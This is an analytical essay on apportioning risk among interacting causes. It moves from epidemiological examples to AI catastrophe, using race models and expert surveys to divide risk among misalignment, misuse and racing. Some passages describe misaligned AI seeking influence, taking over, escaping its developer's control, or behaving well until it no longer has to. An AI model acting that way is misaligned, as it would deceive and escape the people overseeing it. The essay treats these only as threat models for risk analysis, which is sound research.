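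The effects of small cuts cannot be scaled up to divide the whole risk. If the harm requires both A and B, cutting either by a tenth prevents 10% of it, and multiplying each effect by ten would assign 100% to each cause. One alternative is to cut A and B in turn, each time by a tenth of its original level, until both are gone. A's cuts prevent 10%, 9%, 8% and so on down to 1% of the original harm, or 55% in total. B's prevent 9%, 8%, 7% and so on down to 0%, or 45% in total. With cuts of a hundredth, the totals are 50.5% and 49.5%. The starting cause then matters little, but the near-equal split depends on A and B falling at the same pace.

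### Dividing a budget among existential risks

A planner who can reduce causes partially doesn't have to finish with one before starting on another. The planner must then decide how to divide the money among them. Elga and colleagues worked out the best division for several independent existential risks and tested whether people could find it.

In their model, any one catastrophe would end humanity, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. Let s be the present chance of surviving a risk, and a the amount by which spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance. The planner should give priority to the risk with the lowest s/a, because an extra dollar spent on a risk raises s in proportion to a, and a given rise in s increases the overall chance of survival by a larger proportion when s is small.

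Spending on a risk raises its s and lowers its priority. For example, a planner might have $100 million to spend on two risks, X and Y. Humanity has a 20% chance of surviving X, which the full budget would raise to 40%, so s/a is 1. It has a 45% chance of surviving Y, which the full budget would raise to 75%, so s/a is 1.5. The first $50 million should go to X, which raises the chance of surviving X to 30% and its s/a to 1.5, the same as Y's. The planner should then divide the remaining $50 million equally between the two.

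| Spending on X | Spending on Y | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 9.0% |
| $0 | $100 million | 15.0% |
| $50 million | $50 million | 18.0% |
| $100 million | $0 | 18.0% |
| $75 million | $25 million | 18.4% |

Y responds more to money, but spending the whole budget on it gives the worst result of the four ways to use the budget. Spending it all on X, the larger risk, does fairly well but is not the best plan. The best plan is to compare the risks again after each dollar rather than rank them once.

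The study's two experiments had 2,072 participants in the United States who passed an attention check. Each person acted as director of an organization that reduces existential risks and divided an imaginary $100 million among three such risks, in six different tasks drawn from a set of 120. In the first experiment, 783 people saw how much the money would reduce the chance of each disaster. In the second, 797 people saw how much it would raise the chance of avoiding each one, and another 492 also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance.

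People responded much better to what money could achieve than to how low the chance of survival was. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model to people's choices in the first experiment and to the optimal choices. The weight on the chance of survival was 0.97 for people's choices and 3.63 for the optimal ones. The weights on responsiveness to money were much closer, at 2.39 and 2.98.

Elga and colleagues also measured how evenly people spread the money. On a scale where 0 means all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 means it is divided equally, the optimal allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. The comparison appears to use the average allocation for each task, so some of the evenness could come from disagreement among participants, though disagreement would not explain why they underfunded the deadliest risks.

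Changing the presentation in the second experiment did not help. The weight on the chance of survival was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. Showing the multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest instead showing decision-makers whole spending plans, each with its effect on the total risk. Decision-makers would then not have to judge each risk separately, and the method would work just as well for causes that interact in other ways.

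The participants were members of the public, and the model assumes that every dollar spent on a given risk has the same effect. In practice the cheapest improvements usually come first, which would be a reason to spread money more evenly than in the model's solution.

The disasters in the study's illustrated task also had very high probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave humanity a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Elga agreed in the forum discussion that the effect is modest for risks below 10%. For those risks, planners can add up the reductions and spend where they get the largest reduction for their money.

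### Why no order is privileged

If a plan fixes the order in which causes will be removed, that can be a good reason to use that order. Without such a plan, nothing about the risk itself makes one order correct. All 21 lung cancers that needed both smoking and asbestos could be attributed to smoking because it is the larger cause, or to asbestos because it is easier to ban, but neither reason changes how those cancers arose.

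Any single order also leaves out information. With three causes, the shares in one order use only four of the eight values of R, and with ten causes they use 11 of 1,024. Biewen therefore considers it an advantage for a method to use every combination. In the example with 100 cases, the order C, A, B never uses R(A, B), so a reader who sees only its shares cannot tell that removing A and B would prevent 70 cases.

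Analysts can report a risk without choosing an order in at least three ways: by averaging the shares, giving their range, or leaving the interaction unassigned.

**Averaging.** *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* acknowledges that it may seem arbitrary to let the sequence affect the estimate, and offers the average attributable fraction as the solution. The average uses every value of R and gives each cause one number. (Averaging only over orders that follow causal direction gives up some of this neutrality.)

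However, as Biewen points out, splitting one factor into parts can change the averages of the others. Among the asbestos workers, asbestos has an average share of 41%. Suppose an analyst replaces smoking with two causes, starting to smoke and failing to quit, and assumes that smoking does harm only if both are present. The 21 cancers that needed smoking and asbestos now need three causes instead of two, so asbestos gets credit for seven of them instead of ten and a half. Its average falls to 31%, though nothing about asbestos has changed, and the combined share of the two parts of smoking is 66%, up from 56% for smoking as a single cause.

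Reporting a range shows how much each cause's share depends on the order, which an average can conceal. Biewen's study of rising income inequality in Germany between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006 divides the rise among changes in how much the labour market paid people with given characteristics, changes in taxes, and everything else. As with the deaths from air pollution, these are shares of a change over time. Depending on the order, the labour market accounts for 22% to 35% of the rise, with an average of 29%, and taxes for 13% to 28%, with an average of 20%. The ranges show that the division between pay and taxes is not very firm.

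The difficulty with ranges is that the highest shares for different causes come from different orders of removal. Smoking's share of the lung cancers runs from 26% to 86% and that of asbestos from 11% to 71%, but both cannot be above 70%, because smoking's share is 86% only when that of asbestos is 11%. Printing the shares for each order solves this for two or three causes, but ten causes have far too many orders to print.

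**Leaving the interaction unassigned.** Biewen prefers to report the effect of changing each factor alone, and then the interaction separately. In the German example, the labour market alone accounts for 35% of the rise in inequality and taxes alone for 25%, but together they account for 48%, so the interaction is −12 percentage points. Changes in pay moved people towards the bottom of the income distribution, where households usually pay no income tax, so the tax cuts affected fewer people. Biewen argues that a policymaker would want to know this, and that neither a single order nor an average would show it.

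The argument is partly about what it means for an effect to be joint. Naszodi uses the example of instant coffee, which requires both powder and water. If the powder goes in first, adding the water produces all the pleasure of drinking the coffee, so a sequential calculation attributes all of it to the water. If the water goes in first, the pleasure is attributed to the powder. Either result reflects only the order in which the ingredients were added.

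The choice of method can even reverse the direction of an effect. Naszodi studied why the proportion of couples with the same level of education changed in five countries. In Romania between 1977 and 1992, changes in preferences alone made such couples less common. Adding the interaction to the effect of preferences would make preferences appear to have made them more common. In the United States and Portugal, the choice made little difference.

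Epidemiologists can similarly attribute disease to pathways made up of several causes, as Chen and Lee propose in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*. For the asbestos workers, smoking and asbestos together would then have their own entry. Mason and Tu's separate line for interaction has much the same purpose, although its size also depends on which factor they treat as upstream.

Biewen's method depends on the starting point but not on the order. For the asbestos workers, the interaction is 21 extra cancers if the analyst starts with neither cause and adds them. If the analyst starts with both and removes them, the interaction is −21, because the figures for removing each cause separately both include those cancers.

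| Method | Smoking | Asbestos | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 56% | 41% | Divided equally | 97% |
| Range | 26% to 86% | 11% to 71% | Goes to either | 97% |
| Unassigned, starting with neither cause | 26% | 11% | 60% | 97% |
| Unassigned, starting with both causes | 86% | 71% | −60% | 97% |

For changes over time, the earlier date is a natural starting point, but a risk has no such date. The choice of starting point matters because smoking accounts for 26% from one and 86% from the other, before any adjustment for interaction. The interaction has the same size from either starting point, so a reader who knows which one was used can convert one version into the other.

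Publishing the values of R avoids having to choose an order. There are only four for the asbestos workers, and anyone can use them to calculate every row of the table and the shares for whichever order a decision requires.

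## How racing, misalignment and misuse depend on one another

Arguments about how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often involve three factors. *Misalignment* means AI systems pursuing goals that their developers and users did not intend. *Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. *Racing* means competition between AI developers or states that favours speed over safety. Dividing a risk among three factors requires eight values of R, one for each set of removed factors. Epidemiologists can estimate such values from patient data, but there is no dataset of AI catastrophes, so the values for AI must come from arguments, models and expert judgement. These sources all depend on what a world without each factor would be like.

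### What removing each factor could mean

Without misalignment, AI systems would reliably do what is intended, but developers and users can intend different things. A system that refuses to help a user make a deadly virus follows its developer's intentions rather than the user's. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

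Suppose that of 100 possible futures that end in an AI catastrophe, misaligned systems cause 60 and malicious users cause 40. If systems had always done what their developers intended, the 60 would disappear, and so might 20 of the 40, because the systems would refuse harmful requests. Misalignment's attributable fraction would then be 80%. If systems had instead done whatever their users intended, all 40 would remain, and ten new catastrophes might occur in futures that had been safe only because a malicious user's system did not work properly. The fraction would then be 50%. Misalignment is removed first in both calculations, so the fractions differ only because "removing misalignment" can mean either of these changes.

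Removing misuse could also mean two things, either that nobody ever tries to cause harm with AI or that every attempt fails. If nobody tries, states have less reason to fear a rival's AI. If every attempt fails but nobody can be sure the next one will, the fear and any racing it causes remain.

Removing racing could mean having a single developer, or several that coordinate their pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Neither a single developer nor a coordinated pace guarantees caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for future rewards, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the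 contest itself. A single developer has no rival to beat, but it can still be impatient and disregard the danger to the public.

A usable set of definitions is:

- **Without misalignment**, AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, though people may still find ways to misuse them.
- **Without misuse**, no malicious use of AI succeeds.
- **Without racing**, there is one developer, or developers keep to a coordinated pace. The analyst has to choose one of these and say which.

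### How racing can make misalignment worse

The usual argument is that making an AI system safe takes time and money, and a race leaves less of both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of disaster may not restrain the racers. If a catastrophe would ruin both sides whoever caused it, each side counts the same harm whether it wins or loses the race. That harm therefore cancels out when each side decides when to move, leaving the fear of coming second.

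Company leaders describe the pressure in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and replied "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said a joint pause would be very hard to enforce. By September, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) were reporting on OpenAI's appeals under the headline *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. These statements are some, but not strong, evidence that competition makes companies go faster than they would like, because a company risks little by saying it would slow down under conditions it does not expect to be met.

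*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Taking computing power from capability research as well lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. This suggests that much of the harm from a race could come from leaving safety research with too little computing power, even if the pace of development stayed the same. But the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, which restricts how much extra time could help, and the results depend on assumptions about how productive safety research is.

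### A model of the race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, offer a more detailed account of why firms would choose speed. Their working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. It makes these assumptions:

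- Each firm has limited resources and divides them between speed and safety.
- Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but leaves less for safety.
- Safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.
- Being first is enormously valuable, and doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

The paper finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the *conditional doom risk*, the chance that AGI leads to doom if it arrives. Firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI when their number is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though they expect to lose. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026), an account from the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that a firm would suffer from doom even if it left the market, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

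Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on conditional doom risk changes direction at the critical number.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how these results can arise together. In the model, a firm that spends a fraction s of its resources on speed has a probability s of causing doom if it wins. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0, while doom gives every firm −1. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. If the whole industry's resources went into speed, AGI would take one year on average.

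With n identical firms, the arrival of AGI is worth

v = (1 − s)/n − s

to each of them, because each has one chance in n of being the winner and all of them suffer from doom. Each firm keeps adding speed until

1 − 4s = v × s/(s + 0.05).

The left side is what a firm gains from a little more speed. Winning is worth 1 − 2s on average, and the firm subtracts another 2s because going faster makes its own AGI more dangerous. The right side is the value of letting the race continue, which is v discounted for the wait. Solving for s gives the doom risk.

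| Number of firms | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Conditional doom risk | Doom risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −0.13 | 27.8% | 28.2% |

The industry starts with the same total resources in every row. With more firms, a rival is more likely to win, so each firm has less to gain from letting the race continue and puts more into speed.

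The effect of doubling resources on safety depends on the number of firms, and the critical number here is three. With one or two firms, the arrival of AGI is worth having, and doubling resources brings it closer. A firm then has less to lose by slowing down slightly, so it can put a larger fraction of its resources into safety. With five firms, the arrival of AGI is bad for the average firm. Doubling resources brings that loss closer, which makes winning now more tempting, and the fraction spent on safety falls.

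These changes in risk are small and their sizes depend on the assumptions, so their direction is more useful. Restricting computing power could make a crowded race safer but a race between two firms more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

In the same example, racing's attributable fraction depends heavily on what "removing racing" means. With five firms, the doom risk is 27.8%. Merging them into two lowers it to 21.4%, so racing's fraction is 23%. Merging them into one lowers it to 11.6%, for a fraction of 58%. If the five firms stay separate but agree on the pace that is best for them as a group, the risk falls to 5.4%, and racing's fraction is 81%. The agreement is safer than merging into one firm because the five firms weigh the harm doom would do to all of them, while a single developer weighs only the harm to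 itself.

Racing's fraction also depends on the time window, because one developer takes longer to reach AGI than five. Over the first five years, the chance that AGI arrives and causes doom is 20.9% with five firms and 5.1% with one, so racing's fraction is 76% instead of 58%. Part of the drop from 20.9% to 5.1% comes from AGI arriving after the five years, so that part of the risk is only delayed.

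### When competition lowers the risk

In some models, having more rivals does not make the outcome worse. Polborn, one of the NBER paper's three economists, studied a contest in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) in which each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but cause a catastrophe if they pass an unknown threshold, and the least cautious player determines everyone's risk.

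The pressure on a player to loosen its restrictions, starting from a tie, is proportional to

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)),

where N is the number of players, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how far a small advantage decides the contest. A single player is under no pressure. If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe (π = 0.1), the pressure is highest with two players and about a third lower with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals. Two players are the worst case only if the prize is worth less than avoiding the catastrophe. If it is worth ten times as much, the pressure is higher with four players than with two.

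In both Polborn's model and the NBER model, one developer is safer than two, but the models can give different results on whether five are more dangerous than two. An estimate of what would happen without racing is therefore better supported if it assumes a single developer than if it assumes fewer competitors.

Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first. Releasing early wins more of the market, but it shows the other firm whether similar technology is safe. When the chance that the technology is unsafe is fairly low, competition can push both firms to release too early. When the chance is higher, each may hold back and let the other take the risk. When it is higher still, neither releases early, with or without competition.

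In the middle case, competition reduces the immediate danger, although Choi and colleagues count it as a failure because society learns less. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty product but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

Whether rivals can see each other stop may matter as much as how many rivals there are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance an increasingly dangerous technology, and each can stop permanently. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both always stop eventually, though possibly later than a single developer would. If each finds out only after a very long delay, they may both continue until disaster is certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that two evenly matched firms can both pause while their technology is only slightly ahead of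 what is safe, but race once it is far ahead. Rivals may therefore be able to coordinate their pace, but only if they start early enough.

### Racing and misuse

Racing can lead to misuse much as it leads to misalignment. A developer in a hurry may release a system before testing the safeguards against malicious users. It may also spend less on information security, making it easier for somebody to steal the system and remove the safeguards. Fudenberg and Koh mention that the disaster in their model could be a system that allows "bad actors to build a deadly synthetic pathogen", so the same incentives apply whether the danger comes from the AI or from the people using it.

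The link is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. It could weaken if the race became more secretive, because a state that wanted to keep its best AI from a rival might also keep it from criminals.

The fear of misuse can in turn cause racing. During the Second World War, American physicists worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Some feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. Polborn quotes the memoir of Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, who thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But Compton let the work continue after calculations put the chance of such a catastrophe at slightly less than three in a million, a level of precision that Polborn calls "pure fantasy".

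Amodei makes a similar argument about AI, claiming that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain which capabilities China would have to lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a slightly better AI model would lead to military domination.

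*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one side races, its opponent becomes more likely to race. If so, a state that speeds up to prevent a rival's misuse may cause the rival to speed up too.

Racing and misuse can each increase the other, so neither is clearly upstream. Removing misuse would probably reduce racing, but companies would still compete for profits. There would be less misuse without racing, but people could still misuse AI that a single careful developer had released.

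Misalignment may slow racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does if the danger is low compared with the profits, but prefers to stop when the danger is high if its rival stops too. Reliable AI would remove one reason to stop, and would probably also be worth more to whoever built it first. Removing misalignment could therefore increase racing and, as a result, misuse. An estimate that holds racing fixed would then overstate misalignment's share.

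### From racing to war

A race could also cause a catastrophe in which no AI system pursues an unintended goal and nobody uses AI as a weapon. If a government believes its rival is about to build AGI and gain a permanent advantage, it might attack the rival's data centres with ordinary missiles, and the conflict might become nuclear.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would make a preventive attack more or less likely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger to the belief that the first state to build AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This belief could start a war even if it were false. To deter conflict, Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry more resilient.

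This route affects racing's share of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", a factor that makes other dangers more likely or more severe. If racing only amplified misalignment and misuse, its share would be zero when it was removed last, because both would already be gone. If it can also cause a war by itself, some of the risk would remain until racing was removed. In a mathematical model from RAND, an American research institute, the perceived risks of accelerating include conflict between great powers as well as unaligned AGI and misuse, which fits the view that racing can cause a war by itself.

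However, the attack could count as misuse if the missiles were AI-guided, since people would be deliberately using AI to cause harm. And some people would not call a nuclear war over data centres an AI catastrophe. An analyst has to settle both points before calculating R for a world with racing but no misalignment or misuse.

### Shares by type of catastrophe

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. They published the results in 2021.

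Three of the five named scenarios involved misaligned AI: a single system that quickly takes over the world, many systems that seek influence and eventually take it from humans, and systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about. The others were war and misuse. The median answers for all five were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while most respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less.

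These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the wording of the survey shows why such shares can't replace attributable fractions. The misuse scenario excluded misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI. If AI led two states into war and one of them released an AI-designed virus, the catastrophe counted as war, even if there would have been no catastrophe without the virus. Similarly, the scenario about easily measured goals excluded cases where either of the other two misalignment scenarios also occurred. These exclusions prevent double counting, but they do so by assigning the overlap to one cause in advance.

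Racing had no scenario of its own, although it could have contributed to all five.

The share of catastrophes *of a type* is therefore different from the share that would be *prevented* by removing a cause. Suppose that of 100 possible catastrophes, a survey of this kind classifies 50 as misalignment, 30 as misuse and 20 as war. Suppose also that:

- In five of the misalignment cases, somebody would have caused a catastrophe by misusing AI if the misaligned system had not done so first.
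- Eight of the wars became catastrophic only because a state used an AI-designed weapon.
- Racing was necessary for 25 of the misalignment cases, ten of the misuse cases and all 20 wars.

| Factor | Share by type | Share prevented by removing it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | 45% |
| Misuse | 30% | 38% |
| Racing | No category | 55% |

The shares by type, including war's 20%, add up to 100% because each catastrophe counts toward only one type. The shares prevented add up to 138%, and the largest is for the factor missing from the survey.

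Other ways of classifying AI risks differ mainly in where they put racing. Some lists divide the risks into misuse, loss of control and harms to society, while others divide them into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Chin (2025) reviews these lists in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. Chin separates each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model that can help to make one, the event is the release of the weapon, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Racing can help to create the hazard, and misuse turns the hazard into the event. A catastrophe can involve both, so it isn't useful to classify it as only one or the other.

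Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used categories that can overlap in a much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years, which is far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

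If organizations and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, and from competition between developers or states at 16.6%. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance and the rest more than 5%, so the figures add up to over 200%. The total can exceed 100% because several of these catastrophes could happen, and one catastrophe can belong to several categories. The category for dangerous capabilities covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs both in that category and in a separate one for weapons and cyberattacks. The category for competition includes the release of unsafe systems, so it overlaps with both of these categories.

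The experts put the probability that competition, or racing, will lead to a catastrophe at 16.6%. To find racing's attributable fraction, they would also have to estimate the total risk with and without racing. Dividing 16.6% by the sum of all 24 figures would not give racing's share of AI risk.

Saeri and colleagues asked about one alternative world, in which people adopt practical safety measures. Competition is not among the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe in that world, so its figure fell from 16.6% to 10% or less. But that world keeps all the causes and adds safeguards, so the fall measures the effect of the safeguards, not the effect of removing racing. To fill in the eight values of R for misalignment, misuse and racing, a survey would have to ask each expert for the total risk in eight different worlds, and describe each world precisely enough that all the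 experts imagined the same one.

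## Shares of AI risk under all six removal orders

Without expert estimates for all eight values of R, a calculation for misalignment, misuse and racing has to start from invented ones. The inputs below are illustrations, not forecasts:

- Misaligned AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers race, and an 8% chance if they keep to a coordinated pace.
- Misuse has a 10% chance of causing one with racing and a 6% chance without.
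- The two routes to catastrophe are independent, so one can occur whether or not the other does.
- Racing does harm only by raising these two chances.

The total risk is one minus the chance that neither route leads to a catastrophe.

| Factors absent | Calculation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.80 × 0.90 | 28% |
| Racing | 1 − 0.92 × 0.94 | 13.52% |
| Misalignment | Misuse with racing | 10% |
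| Misuse | Misalignment with racing | 20% |
| Racing and misalignment | Misuse without racing | 6% |
| Racing and misuse | Misalignment without racing | 8% |
| Misalignment and misuse | Nothing left for racing to amplify | 0% |
| All three | | 0% |

Take the order racing, misalignment, misuse:

1. Removing racing lowers the risk from 28% to 13.52%. Racing's share is 14.48/28, or 51.7%.
2. Removing misalignment next lowers the risk from 13.52% to 6%. Misalignment's share is 7.52/28, or 26.9%.
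3. Removing misuse last lowers the risk from 6% to zero. Misuse's share is 6/28, or 21.4%.

The other five orders use the same eight values.

| Order of removal | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, misalignment, misuse | 51.7% | 26.9% | 21.4% |
| Racing, misuse, misalignment | 51.7% | 28.6% | 19.7% |
| Misalignment, racing, misuse | 14.3% | 64.3% | 21.4% |
| Misalignment, misuse, racing | 0% | 64.3% | 35.7% |
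| Misuse, racing, misalignment | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Misuse, misalignment, racing | 0% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Average | 26.8% | 47.3% | 25.9% |

Every row adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, because the invented model has no other source of catastrophe. Racing has the largest share in three of the six orders and a share of zero in two others.

Most of this movement comes from catastrophes that need two factors at once. Racing is necessary for 12 of the 20 percentage points of risk from misalignment and 4 of the 10 from misuse. Each of these points counts towards whichever of its two factors is removed first. The interaction term is 37.4 points of share for racing and misalignment and 8.9 for racing and misuse. This is why, when racing is removed second, its share is 14.3% if misalignment was removed first and 42.9% if misuse was.

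Misalignment and misuse have an interaction term of −7.1 points because, in two of the 28 points of risk, either one alone would lead to a catastrophe. Each factor's share is therefore slightly larger when it is removed after the other.

### Which argument leads to which order

In this model, racing is upstream of misalignment and misuse, so removing upstream causes first means removing racing first, then the other two in either order. Averaged over those two orders, racing's share is 51.7%, misalignment's is 27.7% and misuse's is 20.6%. These shares fit the view that racing is the root of the problem.

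It survives one obvious complication. If fear of misuse also drives racing, the two form a loop and neither has to come before the other. The rule then requires only that racing come before misalignment, which three of the six orders do, and racing's average over those three is still 48.8%. (That keeps the eight values as they are. If removing misuse really slowed the race, some of them would change too.)

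Removing the immediate causes first reverses the result. Racing comes last and gets 0%, while misalignment averages 67.9% and misuse 32.1%. This would suit someone asking which kind of event directly causes disaster, because in this model racing never does so by itself.

The rule of removing the largest cause first can be read in two ways. Both start with misalignment, whose own attributable fraction is 64.3%, compared with 51.7% for racing and 28.6% for misuse. A planner who ranks the causes only once, at the start, removes racing second and gives it a share of 14.3%. A planner who recalculates after removing misalignment removes misuse second, because that would now prevent ten percentage points of risk, while removing racing would prevent only four. Racing then gets 0%, even though removing it alone would have cut the risk by more than half, from 28% to 13.5%.

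The recalculated order works well as a plan if misalignment and misuse can be eliminated completely, because removing those two brings the risk to zero, which no other pair of removals does. If better alignment and better safeguards only halve all four chances, the risk falls from 28% to 14.5%, and ending the race then lowers it to 6.9%. Racing's share in last place is then 27% of the original risk instead of 0%. The 0% share is therefore a reason to ignore racing only if the other two problems will be solved outright.

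### Which factor is easiest to reduce

The tractable-first rule depends on a judgement about AI that informed people disagree about, and there is a reasonable case for each of the three answers.

The case for misuse is that safeguards against it already exist in some form. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the risk that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies had to keep their leading models closed and guard them against tricks that defeat their safety training, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. These are ordinary regulations that one country can introduce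 without the agreement of rival states.

But the first of them fails once somebody publishes the weights of a capable enough model, since anyone can then remove its safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is also less sure about biology. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, he treats misuse by weak actors as mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence.

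The case for removing racing is that a race needs chips, which are hard to hide. That month Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold back superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The scenario calls this Plan A. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the two governments would not need to trust each other. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, and the group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing ones. China might accept the deal because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

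Politics is the weak point. The blogger thezvi collects the main objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, and the top ones are that neither America nor China would ever do it. One commentator quoted there thinks China might accept equality with the United States but not a deal that locked in an American lead. In response, thezvi says that agreements with large gains on both sides often look impossible until somebody signs them. Alexander worries more about how long a deal would last. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026 after years of suspension, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A pause of that length would interrupt the race without removing it.

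Maxwell Tabarrok, whose criticism of the scenario is reprinted by thezvi, argues that alignment has improved alongside capabilities and will keep improving because customers want products they can control. If he is right, misalignment is the factor that companies will reduce without being forced to.

Kokotajlo answers that commercial pressure fixes the faults customers notice, but the dangerous failures may be ones that testing does not reveal, since a capable misaligned system could behave well until it no longer had to. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable given enough time, but does not expect developers to have that time at the present pace. On this view, misalignment becomes tractable only once racing has stopped, so the factors cannot be ranked by difficulty without specifying which of the others are still present.

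The shares depend on which factors the analyst judges easier to reduce. Racing gets 51.7% if it is the easiest. If misuse is the easiest, racing gets 42.9% if it is easier to reduce than misalignment and 0% if it is harder. Tabarrok and Kokotajlo disagree about which of those two is easier, so their dispute over how quickly engineers can fix AI systems would determine which share racing gets.

### Changing the assumptions

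The inputs are made up, so it matters which features of the model produce these shares. The table shows each factor's lowest and highest share across the six orders for several versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Racing | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% to 51.7% | 26.9% to 71.4% | 19.7% to 35.7% |
| All four chances divided by ten | 0% to 53.2% | 26.7% to 67.1% | 20.0% to 33.6% |
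| Racing also has its own 5% route | 15.8% to 57.2% | 23.8% to 60.1% | 17.5% to 30.1% |
| Racing amplifies less (16% and 9% without it) | 0% to 15.9% | 52.0% to 71.4% | 27.0% to 35.7% |
| No amplification, separate routes of 20%, 10% and 5% | 11.4% to 15.8% | 54.1% to 63.3% | 24.1% to 31.6% |
| No amplification, separate routes of 2%, 1% and 0.5% | 14.0% to 14.4% | 56.9% to 57.7% | 28.1% to 28.9% |

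Dividing the chances by ten lowers the total risk from 28% to just under 3% and almost eliminates the overlap between misalignment and misuse. If racing is removed last, misalignment's share is 66.4% when it is removed before misuse and 67.1% when it is removed after, compared with 64.3% and 71.4% in the original model. Racing's range widens only slightly, because its share when removed first is close to (12 + 4)/(20 + 10), or 53%, and dividing all four numbers by ten doesn't change that fraction.

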